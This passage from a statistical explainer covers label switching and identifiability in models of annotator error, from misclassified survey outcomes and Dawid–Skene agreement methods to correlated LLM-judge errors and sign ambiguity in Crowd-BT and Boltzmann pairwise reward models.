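- three predictors have non-zero effects, even if each takes only two values.

An earlier study of human papillomavirus infection had three yes/no risk factors, which give eight combinations for estimating six unknowns. Duan and colleagues' theorem implies that the study's model is identifiable only if all three factors affect infection. If one has no effect, the other two give four distinct recorded probabilities, too few to determine the five remaining unknowns.

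### Why a zero effect destroys identification

If β is zero, the recorded probability is (1 − specificity) + J·σ(β₀) for everyone. Every value of x then gives the same equation, so even a predictor with a thousand values leaves one equation for three unknowns. Suppose 5% of people report a heart attack at every value of x. It could be that 5% had one and all the records are right, or that 10% had one, half of them reported it and nobody reported one falsely. A true rate of about 1%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, also fits. Duan and colleagues' proof generalizes this by reducing J slightly and raising the true rate to compensate, which leaves the recorded probability unchanged.

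A predictor with a strong effect helps because it spreads people across the whole S-shaped curve. Where a true yes is very unlikely, almost every recorded yes is an error, so the rate of recorded yeses is close to 1 − specificity. Where a true yes is nearly certain, that rate is close to the sensitivity. A predictor with no effect leaves everyone at the same point on the curve, and one with a weak effect covers only a short stretch, which is not much better in a sample of ordinary size.

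Researchers can still test whether any predictor matters. If every effect is zero, the error rates are not identifiable, which often invalidates the usual tests. Duan and colleagues prove that the likelihood-ratio test of all the effects together still has its standard chi-squared distribution in large samples. When the test covers only some of the effects and the model without them is not identifiable, the distribution is more complicated, and they recommend approximating it by simulation. Neither test can determine the direction of an effect, because the mirror-image solutions have the same likelihood.

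All these results assume that the true risk follows a logistic curve, and Duan and colleagues say that identification depends critically on this assumption. If the true risk could follow any rising curve, an analyst could always take the recorded rates as the true ones, and this would fit exactly. The model estimates error rates from how the recorded rates depart from a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the true risk itself levels off at 80%, the model will treat the missing 20% as unreported cases.

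Duan and colleagues also assume constant error rates and say that models with varying rates need separate study. Hochstedler Webb and Wells let the rates vary with age and gender. In the intermediate draft, they relied on a theorem about mixtures of logistic regressions that requires seven distinct combinations of predictor values. In the later version, they instead cite the conditions that there are at least four distinct values, that effects are non-zero, and that error predictors do not duplicate one another. Age has plenty of distinct values in the heart-attack survey. To support the assumption of non-zero effects, they point out that age, smoking and exercise are known risk factors, which is again medical knowledge from outside the survey.

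### How well the method works in simulations

Hochstedler Webb and Wells tested their method on artificial data with known true labels, generating 500 datasets in each of three settings. In all three settings, about 65% of people were true yes cases, the log-odds of a true yes were 1 − 2x, and a second variable, correlated with x, affected the error rates. One setting had 1,000 people, an average sensitivity of 84.7% and an average specificity of 87.7%. Another, used earlier to illustrate the harm of wrong one-sided assumptions, had 10,000 people and fewer errors. The last had 5,000 people, a sensitivity of 84.6% and nearly perfect specificity.

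The table gives the bias of the estimated slope, which is the average estimate minus the true value of −2. A positive bias means the estimated effect was too weak. The MCMC figures come from the intermediate draft, which used uniform priors.

| Method | 1,000 people, more errors | 10,000 people, fewer errors | 5,000 people, perfect specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the errors | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
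| Assume perfect sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Assume perfect specificity | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| EM with label-switching correction | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| MCMC with label-switching correction | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Ignoring the errors halved the estimated effect in the smallest datasets. EM's estimates averaged within about 5% of the true slope, but individual estimates were typically off by about 0.4. In the datasets of 10,000 people, they were typically off by only 0.09. Allowing for errors in both directions reduced accuracy only slightly, even when specificity was perfect.

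The estimates of how errors depend on the second variable were much worse. In the datasets of 1,000 people, the coefficient linking this variable to false yes records was −1, and the EM estimates were typically off by about 1.5. Hochstedler Webb and Wells attribute this to the small number of true no cases. Each dataset had about 350, and only about 43 of them had a false yes record. But maximising the likelihood directly gave a typical error of only 0.3 for the same coefficient. Both methods maximise the same likelihood, so part of the difference must come from where each search stopped.

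When specificity was perfect, EM estimates of the intercept for false yes records were typically off by almost 29. This error did little harm because intercepts of −5 and −50 both imply that false yes records almost never occur. EM still estimated the average specificity at 99.1%.

The Bayesian results depended on the priors. In the datasets of 1,000 people, where true specificity averaged 87.7%, MCMC estimated 94.0% with uniform priors and 86.2% with the normal priors of the later version. In the heart-attack survey, EM and MCMC disagreed about whether women who had had a heart attack were less likely than men to report it. EM estimated a large difference (coefficient −1.77, standard error 0.04), while the MCMC estimate was compatible with no difference (−0.14, standard error 0.32). Smoking raised the risk of a heart attack in both analyses, with coefficients of 1.54 and 1.07. Hochstedler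 Webb and Wells interpret only the EM results, because EM was usually more accurate in their simulations. Still, the difference in reporting between men and women is much less certain than the effect of smoking.

In all three settings J was above 0.7, so the simulations test how well the method works when the better-than-chance assumption is true. The switching formula shows that if the assumption were false and the true slope were +2, with the intercept and error rates switched to match, the datasets would have exactly the same distribution, so the J rule would select the same estimates. With 10,000 people, the average EM slope estimate would still be −2.01, with the same small spread across datasets.

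## Learning accuracy from agreement between annotators

With one record per person, Duan and colleagues could identify the error rates only because the true risk followed a logistic curve and varied with the predictors. When several people label the same item, their agreement also provides information about the error rates, without requiring predictors or a curve. Annotators who are usually right will often agree with one another, while someone who guesses will agree with the others only half the time. This method assumes that annotators make their errors independently, and it still leaves two solutions, one in which the annotators are mostly right and one in which the true labels are swapped and they are mostly wrong.

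### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. In its example, five anaesthetists assessed 45 patients from a standard form, and one of them assessed every form three times, several weeks apart.

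For a yes/no question, the unknowns are the share of items whose true answer is yes, and a sensitivity and specificity for each observer. The main assumption is conditional independence: given the truth about an item, an error by one observer makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. For three observers,

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | t) = P(s₁ | t) × P(s₂ | t) × P(s₃ | t)

where t is the truth and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three labels. The truth is then the only reason for two observers' labels to be correlated. The anaesthetist who assessed each form three times is an example of how this can fail, since someone who misreads a form once may misread it in the same way a month later.

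Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the EM algorithm, which they call "slow but sure". Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) warn in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the algorithm's result depends heavily on the starting values. This happens, for example, when there is only one record per person.

### What three annotators reveal

The case where each annotator is equally accurate whichever response is better can be solved by hand. Let s_k be +1 if annotator k picks the first response and −1 if they pick the second, and let t be +1 or −1 depending on which response is truly better. Let e_k be +1 when annotator k is right and −1 when they are wrong, so that s_k = t·e_k. The average of e_k is the annotator's reliability:

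E[e_k] = η_k − (1 − η_k) = 2η_k − 1 = θ_k

Multiplying the labels of two annotators removes the truth, because t² = 1:

s_i s_j = t² e_i e_j = e_i e_j

If the errors are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

E[s_i s_j] = E[e_i] × E[e_j] = θ_i θ_j

Call the left-hand side c_ij. It is the share of comparisons on which the two annotators agree minus the share on which they disagree, so anyone can calculate it without gold labels. With three annotators,

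c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (θ₁θ₂)(θ₁θ₃) / (θ₂θ₃) = θ₁²

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the reliabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, so c₁₂ = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Similarly, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. An analyst who knows only these three numbers can calculate

θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

θ₂² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36

θ₃² = 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16

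The square roots are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, or the same numbers with minus signs. The positive roots give back the accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the negative roots give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Since c₁₂ and c₁₃ are positive, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ all have the same sign. A panel of any size also has only two possible sign assignments, one the reverse of the other, as long as the annotators are informative. If each response is equally likely to be better beforehand and all three annotators pick the first, the first set of accuracies gives a 98.8% chance that it is better, and the second set gives 1.2%.

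Agreement can still show that one annotator tends to contradict the rest. Suppose annotator 3 reads the rating scale backwards, so their accuracy is 0.3 instead of 0.7. Then c₁₃ and c₂₃ become −0.32 and −0.24, and the two solutions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Both solutions put annotator 3 on the opposite side of 0.5 from the other two, but the data do not show whether annotator 3 or the other two are better than chance.

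### Why two annotators are too few

Two annotators give only one equation, θ₁θ₂ = c₁₂. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 100% and 74%, 98% and 75%, or about 85% each. Each combination has a mirror image. An analyst can narrow these down to one pair of mirror images only by assuming that both annotators are equally accurate, as in the earlier example, where both were 80% accurate or both were 20% accurate.

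If the order of the responses is random, we can't estimate an annotator's accuracy from how often they pick the first response. The first response is better half the time, so an annotator of any accuracy picks it half the time.

If sensitivity and specificity differ, two annotators leave five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of true yes cases. Their labels have four possible combinations, whose probabilities sum to 1, so they give only three equations. Three annotators give seven equations for seven unknowns.

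Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes/no variables. It has 15 equations and 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many sets of parameters can fit the same data. Their proof for the three-annotator case uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about when a three-way table of numbers splits into simpler parts in only one way.

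For two hidden classes and three annotators, Kruskal's condition requires the annotators' ranks to add up to at least 6. An annotator's rank is 2 if their labels depend on the truth (J is not zero) and 1 if they do not, so the condition holds only if all three annotators are informative. Allman and colleagues conclude that the parameters are then identifiable "up to label swapping". They consider this largely sufficient in practice, at least with maximum likelihood, but for a reward model the choice between the two labelings determines which responses count as good.

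### The conditions for a unique answer

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study the case with equal accuracy for both classes, using the same three-annotator formula. They prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three annotators have a reliability other than zero and the sum of all reliabilities is positive. The first condition determines the sizes of the reliabilities and the second determines their signs, through the identity

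θ_k × (θ₁ + … + θₙ) = θ_k² + (sum of c_ik over all other annotators i)

We can compute the right-hand side from the agreement rates. If the sum in brackets is positive, θ_k has the same sign as the right-hand side. For annotator 3, who read the scale backwards, the right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.32 − 0.24 = −0.40, so the method correctly gives this annotator a negative reliability. If the other two had read the scale backwards instead, the agreement rates would be the same, and the method would wrongly give annotator 3 a negative reliability.

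Karger and colleagues similarly assume that average reliability is positive in the population from which the annotators come. They explain that label switching makes some such assumption necessary. If the average were known to be negative, their algorithm would work equally well with its final answers reversed.

Even when both conditions hold, the estimates can be poor. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items needed to estimate the sizes of the reliabilities grows roughly as 1/a⁴, where a measures how reliable the most informative annotators are, so halving a multiplies the number of items needed by about sixteen. The signs also become harder to determine as the sum of the reliabilities approaches zero.

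They tested several methods on six public datasets with known answers. On one dataset of web-search judgments, majority voting was wrong on 14% of items and their own method on 3%. On most of the others, no method clearly improved on majority voting. On a language dataset called RTE, majority voting was wrong on 10% of items, while one algorithm based on agreement between annotators was wrong on 89%. Reversing all of that algorithm's answers would have reduced its error rate to 11%, so it had apparently extracted nearly as much information as majority voting but swapped the two labels.

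### When annotators share a preference for length

Conditional independence fails if annotators share a habit unrelated to quality. Suppose three annotators all favour longer responses, and the longer response is better in half of the comparisons. Each annotator picks the better response 90% of the time when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter, so each is 70% accurate overall. Their errors are otherwise independent.

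Any two annotators agree on 82% of comparisons where the longer response is better and on 50% of the others, or 66% overall. Independent annotators with the same 70% accuracy would agree on only 58%. The formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy. Every c_ij is 0.32, so the estimated reliability is √0.32 ≈ 0.57 and the estimated accuracy is 78% instead of the true 70%.

The inferred preferences are also less accurate than the fitted model predicts. Because the three estimated accuracies are equal, the model's best guess is the majority choice, with a predicted accuracy of 88%. The majority is in fact right on 97% of comparisons where the longer response is better and on 50% of the others, or about 74% overall. It also picks the longer response 74% of the time, so the inferred preferences match length exactly as well as they match quality.

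This cannot be detected from the three annotators' labels, because the independent model has three unknown reliabilities to fit to three agreement rates and therefore fits perfectly. Adding a fourth annotator with the same habit would make a test possible, but the test would be weak, since all four would agree on 39.1% of comparisons and the independent model predicts 37.8%.

Adding annotators can even make the result worse. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the comparisons, and each annotator is right 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. Each annotator's accuracy is 60%, but a large panel's majority would pick the longer response almost every time and be right on only half of the comparisons. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this kind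 of failure can persist in models where judges influence one another's votes. Even when every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep getting a substantial share of answers wrong however many judges are added. In the paper's three-judge example, such a method assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge.

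The analyst could include length as a second hidden variable. Quality and length together would make four hidden classes. The general result of Allman and colleagues requires five yes/no annotators to identify them and excludes special cases, such as annotators who all behave identically. Even if the classes were identified, their names would be arbitrary, so the analyst would still have to decide which difference between them is quality and which is length.

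Medical statisticians knew about the problem of shared errors long before reward models existed. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) simulates observers whose errors depend on one another. In one case, two fairly accurate observers shared errors and a third was less accurate. With the dependence at half its maximum strength, a condition that affected 5% of people appeared to affect 7%. Annotators can also err together when items differ in difficulty, for example when some pairs of responses are close. *Reliable Crowdsourcing under the Generalized Dawid-Skene Model* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) analyses an extension of the Dawid-Skene model that gives each item its own difficulty.

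### Shared errors among language-model judges

Developers also use language models as annotators and often combine the votes of several. These judges are cheap enough to give every comparison many labels, but their errors are far from independent. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. This describes how precise an average over the panel is, and does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

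In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on four datasets. Three of the datasets concern inferences between sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and have labels from 100 people per item. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of responses in which the preferred one is known. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, the error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.2 effective votes. On RewardBench they amounted to 2.0.

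The table shows accuracy on each dataset. The last column is Kohli's estimate of how accurate the majority vote would have been if judges with the same individual error rates had voted independently.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
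| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model helped on one dataset, hurt slightly on two and made no difference on RewardBench. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli estimates that human annotators were about twice as independent, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But these three datasets define the correct answer as the majority choice of 100 people. An error that most people share therefore counts as correct, so the comparison cannot measure the shared human bias that matters most for a reward model.

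Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that judges' errors on preference data were similarly correlated. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies therefore did not make their errors independent.

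A low correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of another set of comparisons, choosing those where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the response that the reversal would make wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel appear more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. Calculating error correlations also requires knowing which votes are errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels for this, and their methods need about 100.

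Some methods try to separate shared biases from quality. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors, such as verbosity or formality, that affect all the judges. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, point out that this still relies on assumptions about the structure of the judges' scores. They consider a simple model in which each score is a weighted sum of two independent, standard normal hidden quantities, quality and a nuisance such as length. They prove that the scores alone can't identify which combination of the two is quality, even with unlimited data, because rotating the two sets of weights into each other leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. This ambiguity is worse than label switching, which leaves only two solutions.

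As a remedy, they rewrite a response to change its length or formatting while trying to keep its quality the same, and ask the same judges to score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores reveals a bias, which the method then reduces. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the method was 64.6% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the best existing method they tested. It did better than its competitors on eleven of twelve datasets. It can correct only for biases the experimenters think to test, and it relies on the rewrites leaving quality unchanged.

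Without conditional independence, agreement can at best rule out some possibilities. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) takes this approach, keeping every evaluation that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those with correlated errors. For example, if two annotators disagree on 26% of comparisons, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates must add up to at least 26% and at most 174%. Both mirror-image solutions from the three-annotator example fall within this range.

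### How many labels preference datasets hold

The three-annotator formula needs only two labels per comparison, provided that the same annotators often judge the same comparisons and the dataset records who gave each label. The value of c₁₂ comes from comparisons that annotators 1 and 2 both judged, and likewise for c₁₃ and c₂₃. These can be three separate sets if the developers assign comparisons at random. In the earlier example, with 1,000 shared comparisons for each pair of annotators, the estimate of annotator 1's accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

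Many preference datasets, including most of the summarisation data, have only one label per comparison. No two annotators label the same comparison, so their agreement rates cannot be measured and the formula cannot be used.

Some recent datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference and the research reports of Lv and colleagues, have three or more. For learning accuracies, the number of comparisons per annotator matters as well. Karger and colleagues find that their method improves on majority voting only if

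(l − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

where l is the number of labels per item, r the number of items per annotator and q the average of θ². They tested this with 28 people who each judged which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours. With q at about 0.175, the formula predicted an improvement above roughly five labels per item, and in practice it took about eight. Annotators in that experiment labelled few items when l was small. By the same formula, three labels per item would suffice if each annotator judged at least 18 items, which is realistic for paid preference annotators. With one label per item, the left-hand side is zero however many items each annotator judges.

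Filtering can make even a dataset with several labels per comparison unsuitable for estimating accuracy. Any five choices between A and B include at least three identical ones, so keeping only the three labels that agree best makes every remaining set unanimous. Every c_ij is then 1, and the formula returns an accuracy of 100% or 0% for every annotator. The developers of HelpSteer3-Preference applied this filter to graded preferences, so the remaining labels need not be unanimous, but the filter still removed disagreement that the formula relies on. Analysts should therefore estimate accuracy from the original labels.

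When each comparison has only one label, the remaining option is to compare each annotator's choices with the predictions of a reward model fitted to everyone's choices. The form of the reward model determines whether this identifies the annotators' accuracies.

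## The same ambiguity in pairwise comparisons

Judging annotators against a reward model requires a formula that contains both the rewards and the annotators' accuracies. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed the best-known one, Crowd-BT, for jobs such as ranking texts by reading difficulty. In Crowd-BT the true preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, and annotator k records it with probability η_k and its opposite with probability 1 − η_k. The dataset can therefore show A over B because the annotator preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the annotator preferred B and recorded the opposite:

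P_k(A over B) = η_k σ(Δ) + (1 − η_k) σ(−Δ)

where Δ = r(A) − r(B). An accuracy of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 0.5 the probability is 0.5 whatever the gap, so the labels of someone who guesses have no influence on the rewards. When the accuracy is near 0, a recorded choice of A counts as evidence for B. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over simpler models, since Crowd-BT can ignore people who click at random and correct the labels of people who misunderstood the task.

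### Reversing every reward

Replace r by −r, and every η_k by 1 − η_k. The gap becomes −Δ, and the formula gives

P′ = (1 − η_k) σ(−Δ) + η_k σ(Δ) = P

Suppose two annotators have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. They choose A 68.5% and 63.9% of the time. If B's reward is instead 1 higher than A's and the accuracies are 0.1 and 0.2, they choose A at the same rates. A reward r and its reverse −r therefore fit the recorded preferences equally well when the annotators' accuracy is unknown, just as the two solutions did for heart attacks.

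The cause is also label switching. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with rewards r and the other with rewards −r, where η_k is the weight of the first. Swapping the names of the two components turns r into −r and η_k into 1 − η_k. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies the general case, in which two types of user each have their own scores.

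The symmetry remains when the reward model is a neural network. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so reversing the signs of its weights turns a network for r into one for −r. Requiring the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero does not remove the symmetry, because their negatives also sum to zero.

One of Chen and colleagues' additions looks as if it might settle the direction. To keep the estimated rewards finite when some items never lose to others, they add an imaginary item with reward r₀ and a perfect annotator, who compares it with every real item. A perfect annotator would normally be a source of gold labels. But this one records one win and one loss against each item, which adds

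log σ(r₀ − r_i) + log σ(r_i − r₀)

to the log-likelihood for item i. Reflecting all the rewards about r₀ merely exchanges the two terms.

Some models of annotator error lack the symmetry because they allow random answers but not reversed ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Their choice probability is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which is Crowd-BT with an accuracy of 0.95 for everyone. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests estimating the share of random answers from the data, but any share between 0 and 1 implies an accuracy between 50% and 100%. FactorBT, from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), mixes true preferences with choices that depend on irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. In all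 three models, −r fits worse than r only because the designers ruled out annotators who are usually wrong.

### Why one annotator cannot switch alone

Changing only the first annotator's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the predicted share of choices for A from 68.5% to 31.5%. Reversing the gap would restore that share, but it would also lower the second annotator's share for the same pair from 63.9% to 36.1%. As with the agreement formula, we can tell from the data that two annotators contradict each other, but not which of them is right.

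If two annotators have only one response in common, one can be switched without the other. Suppose the first compares A with B and the second compares B with C. We can reflect A's reward about B's, for example from 3 to 1 when B's reward is 2. This reverses the gap between A and B and leaves the gap between B and C unchanged. To rule this out, the annotators must have two responses in common, with different rewards, and each annotator's own comparisons must connect those two responses. Neither annotator can then be switched alone, because the gap between the two responses would have to change sign for one annotator and keep its sign for the other.

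Preference datasets seldom have such overlaps because, as Sun and colleagues note, each response usually appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free reward and every comparison had one label, each annotator's direction could flip independently. With thirty annotators, more than a billion combinations of directions would fit the data equally well.

When annotators judge no pairs in common, a shared reward model has to connect their labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and each annotator has judged varied pairs, one set of weights has to explain everyone's choices, so reversing it for one annotator reverses it for all. A flexible network offers less protection. If one annotator labels only medical answers and another only poems, the network could learn rewards that are reversed for medicine and correct for poetry. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini,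 Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared network on labels from annotators who never judge the same pair, but notes that sharing parameters helps optimisation without proving identifiability. Assigning prompts to annotators at random reduces the risk, because then no topic is labelled by only one person.

### Showing the responses in both orders

In the heart attack example, "better than chance" had three meanings, and one could hold while another failed when sensitivity and specificity differed. In a pairwise comparison, we can take "yes" to mean that the first response is better. Sensitivity is then the probability of a correct label when the first response is better, and specificity is the probability of a correct label when the second is better. Someone who tends to choose whichever response comes first has higher sensitivity than specificity.

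If A is truly better, the annotator records this with probability equal to the sensitivity when A comes first, and equal to the specificity when A comes second. When the order is random, each happens half the time, so

η = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The full Crowd-BT probability averages in the same way:

A first: sensitivity × σ(Δ) + (1 − specificity) × σ(−Δ)

A second: specificity × σ(Δ) + (1 − sensitivity) × σ(−Δ)

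Average: ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a gap of 1, the annotator chooses A 73.9% of the time when it comes first and 53.9% of the time when it comes second. The average is 63.9%, the same as for an annotator who is 80% accurate in both orders.

If we identify responses by their content instead of their position, sensitivity and specificity both equal η, the annotator's accuracy averaged over both orders. The three versions of the better-than-chance assumption are then equivalent, even for an annotator with a position bias. For example, an annotator with a positional sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.40 is usually wrong when the second response is better, but is 67.5% accurate over both orders.

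Random order also lets developers measure position bias without gold labels. Subtracting the second line above from the first leaves sensitivity − specificity (0.2 in the example), whatever the gap. The mirror-image solution gives the same difference, so label switching does not affect it.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that randomising the order of responses separates a language-model judge's position bias from the responses' scores, but leaves its bias toward some feature of a response mixed into the scores. In one test, a model of 30 responses had 32 unknowns, and the comparisons could determine only 30. They could not determine the constant that can be added to every score without affecting the comparisons, or how much of each score came from quality rather than the favoured feature.

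Swapping the responses after annotators have judged them is a weaker remedy than randomising the order beforehand. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that random swapping combines the two error rates into one, weighted by how often the first response was truly better. In the paper's example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.5, so the combined error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The error rate would have been 25% if the same annotator had seen the pairs in random order.

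A combined error rate also does not show which pairs are mislabelled. Nishimori and colleagues mention annotators who favour GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. If GPT-4's response always came first, such an annotator would mislabel every pair in which the second response was better. Swapping the order of the responses afterwards would leave the errors on the same pairs, and the reward model could learn a preference for GPT-4's style from them.

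### When competence scales the reward gap

In Crowd-BT, an annotator makes errors at the same rate on easy and hard pairs. Shejole and colleagues prefer a model in which the annotator responds more or less sharply to the gap. It has the name Boltzmann-rational, after a formula from physics, and the probability is

P_k(A over B) = σ(b_k Δ)

where b_k is the annotator's competence. A competence of 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, 0 gives random choices and −1 gives reversed ones. The table compares the two models after setting b so that they agree at a gap of 1.

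| Reward gap | Chooses A, Crowd-BT with η = 0.9 | Chooses A, Boltzmann with b = 0.776 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

As the gap between two options grows, errors disappear in the Boltzmann model but level off at 10% in Crowd-BT. Christiano and colleagues added random answers to their model because they thought human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that language-model judges rarely reverse the truth but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, object to Crowd-BT on mathematical grounds, because its reversals do not extend naturally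 to rankings of three or more items.

People probably make both kinds of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, includes a competence parameter and a separate probability of reversing the answer. Omitting the reversals would be risky when modeling human annotators, since a misclick is as easy on an obvious pair as on a close one.

The Boltzmann model has a larger ambiguity than Crowd-BT. Its probability depends only on the product b_kΔ, so multiplying all rewards by any nonzero c and dividing all competences by c leaves it unchanged. For example, two annotators with competences of 1 and 0.5 and a reward gap of 2 fit the data exactly as well as competences of 2 and 1 with a gap of 1, or −1 and −0.5 with a gap of −2. The data therefore determine neither the scale nor the direction of the reward.

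Hosseini and colleagues prove that no other ambiguity remains, apart from the usual additive constant, if comparisons connect all the items and shared comparisons connect all the annotators. Since σ never takes the same value twice, the choice probabilities determine b_kΔ for every pair that annotator k judged. Any other solution must therefore multiply all of that annotator's gaps by the same factor. If two annotators share a pair with a non-zero gap, their factors must be equal, and chains of such shared pairs extend this equality to all the annotators. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for the case where every annotator can compare every pair.

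Developers usually fix the scale by convention. Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to have an average of zero and a root-mean-square of 1, while Hosseini and colleagues set the largest competence, ignoring signs, to 1. The reversed solution also satisfies both conventions. Xu and colleagues obtain a unique solution by requiring every competence to be positive, which they describe as a sign convention. This requirement is also an assumption about the judges, because it rules out judges who contradict one another. If all the judges preferred worse responses, the method would still return positive competences, but with a reversed ranking. Xu and colleagues warn that competence measures sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness.

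Jin and colleagues allow negative competence and recognise the problem, but they describe it loosely. They write that multiplying either the scores or the competences by a negative constant leaves the loss unchanged. Reversing the sign of only one reverses every predicted preference, so the loss stays the same only if both signs change.

A similar ambiguity appears when a reward model estimates uncertainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability. The multiplier cannot be negative because a standard deviation cannot be negative, so in this model comparisons determine the direction of the rewards but not their scale. Again, they determine the direction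 because the model assumes that no annotators are reversed.

Losing the scale does much less damage than losing the direction. In the reinforcement-learning objective r − β log(π/π₀), doubling r has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, which developers tune anyway. Nishimori and colleagues prove that optimising any reward that ranks responses correctly raises the expected true reward above the original model's. Applying their theorem to −r shows that optimising a reversed reward lowers the expected true reward.

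### Separating accuracy from scale

Crowd-BT does not have the same freedom of scale. Since σ(Δ) = 1/2 + tanh(Δ/2)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, we can rewrite its probability as

P − 1/2 = θ × [σ(Δ) − 1/2] = (θ/2) tanh(Δ/2)

The reliability θ sets the height at which the curve levels off, and the rewards determine how far along the curve each pair lies. When the reward gap Δ is small, tanh(Δ/2) is close to Δ/2, so P − 1/2 is about θΔ/4 and depends only on the product θΔ. An annotator who makes more errors then looks almost the same as one whose rewards are closer together.

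To separate the two, we need reward gaps of different sizes whose relation we know. Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 repeatedly compares three responses, where A's reward is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C 68.5% of the time, and A to C 80.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model without errors fits the 68.5% with a gap of 0.776. The gap between A and C must then be 1.552, which predicts that the annotator prefers A to C 82.5% of the time, so the lower observed rate is the evidence of error.

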